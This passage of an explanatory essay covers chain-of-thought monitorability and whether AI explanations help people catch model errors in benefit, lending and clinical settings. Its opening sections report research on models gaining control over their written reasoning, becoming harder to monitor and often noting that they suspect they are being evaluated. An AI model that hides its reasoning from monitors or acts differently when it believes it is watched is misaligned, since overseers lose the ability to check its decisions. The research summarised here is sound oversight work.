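
Two months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how much control models have over what they write in it. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text before further training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in network design also had this effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

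Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how revealing the text is. Inc. Russia adds that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection, and that such control doesn't prove an intention to deceive. It also notes that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation.

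The decline fits Jia and Mu's results. A newer model may be able to evaluate a claim without writing much, even if an older model had to work through it in writing, so better models could produce less informative text even if nobody wanted them to.

Developers may be able to counteract this. Jia, Benton and Easley changed how models learn from their own answers, to discourage shortcuts that bypass the text, and found that the models' reasoning then revealed such shortcuts more often. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded three models for writing text that is informative about their output. Other training had made these models' reasoning less revealing, and Bakker and Anwar report that monitoring improved for all three. Neither study shows that its method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

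### What a caseworker may infer

The caseworker can check the model's reasons as she would any other argument. If the model writes that the claimant has savings above the legal limit, she can look at the bank statement and the rule. If the savings do exceed the limit, the refusal is justified however the model reached it. She needs to be more careful with the sentence about electricity, because high use is weak evidence of a partner and the claimant may have another explanation.

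If the text relies on something improper, such as the claimant's nationality, the caseworker should set the recommendation aside and report it. She learns much less if the text doesn't mention anything improper. Suppose nationality influences 10% of the model's refusals, and the text mentions it in 25% of those and never otherwise. After reading a refusal that doesn't mention nationality, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it had an influence only from 10% to 7.7%. If the text mentioned it in 89% of the influenced refusals, her estimate would fall to about 1%. The 25% and 89% rates were measured using hints in exam questions, so she doesn't know what rate applies to nationality in benefit claims.

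She also can't infer that the electricity bill decided the case, or that the model would have recommended approval without it. The agency can test this by changing one fact and running each version of the claim several times, since a language model's answers can vary. If the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the fraud note in the file and 8 of 20 without it, the note clearly mattered, even though the reasoning never mentioned it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of language models are hard or impossible to detect without such comparisons, because each answer can look sensible by itself.

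If the agency copied the model's reasons into its refusal letter without these checks, it would be vouching for an unverified account of the decision. The caseworker can write a better letter by stating the facts and rules she has confirmed herself.

### What would settle it

Researchers could test written reasoning much like any other explanation method, by asking people to predict how the model's recommendation on a closed benefit claim would change if one fact changed. Some people would see the reasoning and others would not. The facts changed should include some that ought to matter, such as income, and some that ought not to, such as nationality or an old suspicion of fraud.

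Researchers should also count how often the text mentions the improper facts when those facts change the recommendation. Even if the text mentioned them in all of 300 randomly chosen cases of this kind, it could still omit them in about 1% of such cases overall. The files would have to look like ordinary work, because models may suspect that they are being tested. Exame reports that on one OpenAI test, models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use sessions examined.

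Outside researchers would need access to the full reasoning and would have to repeat the test for each new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers provide this access and publish figures on how faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps monitors. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made all the recommended disclosures.

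If the reasoning helped people predict the effect of the fraud note about as well as the effect of income, the agency could reasonably treat it as an account of how the model decided. But if it helped only with the facts it mentions, a claimant refused because of an old suspicion of fraud would still get a letter giving her electricity bill as the reason.

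## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

The caseworker who reads the model's remarks about an electricity bill is there partly to catch its mistakes. Most people expect her to do this better if she can see why the model recommends a refusal, because a bad reason should make her suspicious. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) notes that recent regulatory guidance calls for explanations to limit the harm from a model's errors.

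Besides overrelying on wrong advice, people can underrely on a model by rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. To reduce both, an explanation has to help people tell correct advice from wrong.

This kind of change may not show up in the total number of correct decisions. Suppose the bank's analyst reads 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

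| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendations accepted (of 80)** | 72 | 76 |
| **Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20)** | 10 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions** | 82 | 82 |

The analyst is right just as often with explanations, but his overreliance has risen from 50% to 70%.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the model's weights. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

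People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were much better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice any more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Going by the reported test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second.

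In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

This poses a problem for Rudin, because the visible model was readable and people understood it. Knowing how a model works and noticing its mistakes seem to be separate skills. But the researchers themselves used the weights to work out which apartments the model would overprice, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Their participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for catching a mistake.

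### Explanations that persuade

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, while the AI did so 87% of the time and people with the AI's help did so 75% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often makes them more accurate, whether or not they understand the AI.

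Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. Some groups of about 100 people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others of similar size also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases in the reviews and, for the exam questions, short arguments that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a preparation book. Participants earned more for correct answers.

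On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve this combined accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the exam, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

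The exception was the book reviews, where people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so the researchers suggest that they noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who already know enough to catch the AI's errors.

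### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and showed them descriptions and chest x-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

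| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 points |
| **Ordinary model with explanations** | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points |
| **Biased model with explanations** | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians therefore had the evidence they needed to notice the bias, but most of the damage remained.

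The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the 11.3-point loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be nothing or more than half the loss. But a hospital could not rely on such explanations to protect against a biased model, because clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people fail to catch mistakes because checking isn't worth the effort. Reading an explanation of an exam answer takes about as much work as answering the question. People who are unwilling to answer the question themselves are usually unwilling to read the explanation too, so they accept the AI's advice.

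Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. A simulated AI told participants which of four exits was the right one, and was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. On the largest mazes, participants who saw the path accepted the AI's wrong answers less often.

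The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted its mistakes about as often as when it gave no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, but the estimated effect of the highlighted path was more than twice as large.

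The same reasoning can be applied to the bank. The value to the analyst of checking a recommendation is roughly

p × q × B − c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the share of mistakes the check would catch, B is what catching one is worth to him, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and catching a mistake is worth 200 minutes of his time.

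| | Time needed | Mistakes caught | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assess the application from scratch** | 30 minutes | 100% | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| **Compare a list of Shapley values with the file** | 18 minutes | 50% | 10 − 18 = −8 |
| **Check one marked entry on a bank statement** | 4 minutes | 60% | 12 − 4 = +8 |

Accepting the recommendation unchecked has a value of zero, so the analyst will ignore the Shapley values but look at the marked entry. If the application were simple enough to assess from scratch in 5 minutes, he would do that instead, and no explanation would change his behaviour. If catching a mistake were worth 400 minutes to him and he had no explanation, he would assess even the difficult application from scratch.

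The formula also suggests that people will check good models less. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong, even the 4-minute check would not be worth the analyst's time, so he would accept every mistake, however clear the explanation. B is also how much the mistake matters to the analyst, not to the applicant who loses the loan. A bank that pays its analysts by the number of files they finish should expect them to overlook mistakes.

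The maze experiments are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a highlighted path is an unusual kind of explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether the answer is right, without knowing anything about the AI. A heat map on a chest x-ray shows where the network responded, but a doctor still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who worked on the study of reviews and exam questions, argued in 2023 that explanations help people decide only if they make the answer easier to verify. The marked bank statement meets that condition because the analyst can see whether the payment was late. He could check this even if the model had ignored the payment, so an explanation that helps him catch mistakes need not be faithful to the model.

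Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. In a study that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, such measures reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more good advice. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### What many experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. It led to losses on decision tasks, and results were better on tasks that involved creating something.

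*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a version of this exercise that AI agents update as new studies appear, estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The agents find the studies and extract the results with very little human involvement, so misread papers could affect the figure. Like the earlier figure, though, it shows a loss.

These averages cover experiments with and without explanations, so they don't isolate what explanations contribute. But they suggest that adding a person to an accurate system is a weak safeguard if that person can't tell which recommendations to overrule. They are less informative about rare disasters, because a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents the few mistakes that would kill someone.

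### Recent evidence from medicine

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. Adding the map produced about seven more correct readings out of 875, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The surgeons also saw the map only after the prediction had corrected some of their mistakes, so there were fewer left for the map to correct.

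Other studies in the review measured whether people understood, trusted or liked the explanations. Afroogh and colleagues trace the emphasis on trust to a research programme that DARPA, the American military research agency, began in 2016. One of the studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave heat maps high ratings. Such ratings are little evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, because a doctor may like an explanation and still do worse if it makes her trust wrong predictions as much as right ones.

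The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 physicians diagnosed patients from radiological images. One group worked alone, and three received a language model's advice in different forms. Those who saw the model's chain of thought were the most accurate, about 12 percentage points above the physicians without AI and about 7 points above those who saw only the model's diagnosis.

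This fits the view that explanations help when they make a model's answer easier to check. A physician can compare a sentence such as "the mass has a smooth border" with the image in a few seconds, whereas a heat map contains no claim to check. A list of possible diagnoses helped less than the chain of thought, so the benefit did not come from extra text alone. But each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, and the advantage over the bare diagnosis was barely statistically significant. The experiment needs to be repeated with other models and with wrong advice whose errors don't show in the written reasoning.

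### What developers can find

Developers have more time than a doctor and can examine thousands of explanations instead of one. If a flaw shows up in 5% of a model's explanations, a developer who reads 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, though she still has to recognise it as a flaw.

Explanations sometimes help developers catch a model's mistakes. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded facts. A closer look at the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. People can see what is wrong with this pattern even if they didn't suspect it beforehand. If the hospital's chaplains changed their routine, the predictions would change even though the patients were no sicker or healthier.

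"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested this with 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students judged a network trained to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow. After seeing ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, 10 students trusted the network and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect was large, but the explanations highlighted something everyone can name, and the two mistakes had already given the students a hint.

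Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a harder case in 2022, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image networks to rely on planted clues, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the clue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see as objects, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted clue that the network did not use, so a developer who followed up every such warning would waste time on networks that had nothing wrong with them.

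Explanations are therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one, although they can do both when the flaw has a plain meaning, as with the priest's visit and asthma in the pneumonia records. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests a more systematic search, in which developers compare the inputs that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to mistakes. It warns that the two lists may overlap. If blood pressure dominates both, for example, the comparison won't reveal why the model failed.

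Developers can also misread their tools. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used SHAP plots and additive models. They found that many trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

### Are the experiments fair to explanations?

Defenders of explanations reply that most of these studies used laypeople, short tasks and explanations that did not reflect what the model did. The studies with apartments, reviews and mazes did use laypeople, but the clinicians and neurosurgeons were working in their own field. Expertise may help more when explanations use experts' own terms. Cinà and colleagues imagine a doctor who finds certain lab results worrying and learns that a model treats them as harmless, which gives her a specific reason to doubt its prediction.

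Unfaithful explanations can't account for the main negative results either. The people pricing apartments saw the model's actual weights, and the biased model's heat maps pointed to the irrelevant features it was using. In both cases people had accurate information about the model and did not use it to correct the mistake. Faithfulness still matters to developers and regulators, who want to know how the model behaves.

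The complaint about short tasks is harder to answer. A doctor who works with the same system for a year might learn that its explanations look odd whenever it is about to fail, and could report the pattern. Or she might stop reading them after a month, once she has seen several hundred that were fine. A 20-minute experiment can't show which would happen.

### A trial in one emergency department

A hospital could find out whether explanations help its own doctors catch a model's mistakes. Suppose the model reads chest x-rays and advises emergency doctors whether a patient has pneumonia. Researchers could add past cases to the doctors' ordinary training work over six months, so that a wrong answer would harm no one. A panel of specialists would determine each diagnosis beforehand from later tests and the patient's recovery. The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the model actually made,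 including some on images from a new scanner and on unusual patients, because doctors might find made-up errors easier to spot.

The researchers would randomly assign doctors to one of five groups:

- no AI
- the model's recommendation and its confidence
- the recommendation, its confidence and an explanation
- the same, but with the explanation taken from another patient
- the recommendation, its confidence and a warning when the patient is unlike those in the training data

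The borrowed explanations work like a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers secretly scrambled the explanations doctors saw when choosing insulin doses. If real and borrowed explanations reduced overreliance equally, the doctors would be benefiting from slowing down, not from the content of the explanations. If borrowed explanations made them accept more advice, the doctors would be finding explanations persuasive regardless of content.

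The researchers would mainly measure the share of wrong recommendations each group accepted, the share of right ones it rejected, and the time per case. They would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%. If the model is wrong in one case in ten, that means 3,900 readings per group, or 100 from each of 39 doctors. They would need somewhat more in practice, because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. They should also compare the first month with the last to see whether doctors had learned from the explanations or stopped reading them.

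The hospital should decide beforehand how many extra rejections of good advice it would accept for each mistake caught. If explanations did no better than the warning about unusual patients, the hospital could use the warning, which doctors can read in a few seconds. If explanations did clearly better than both the warning and the borrowed explanations, the hospital would have good reason to make its doctors read them, at least until it replaced the model.
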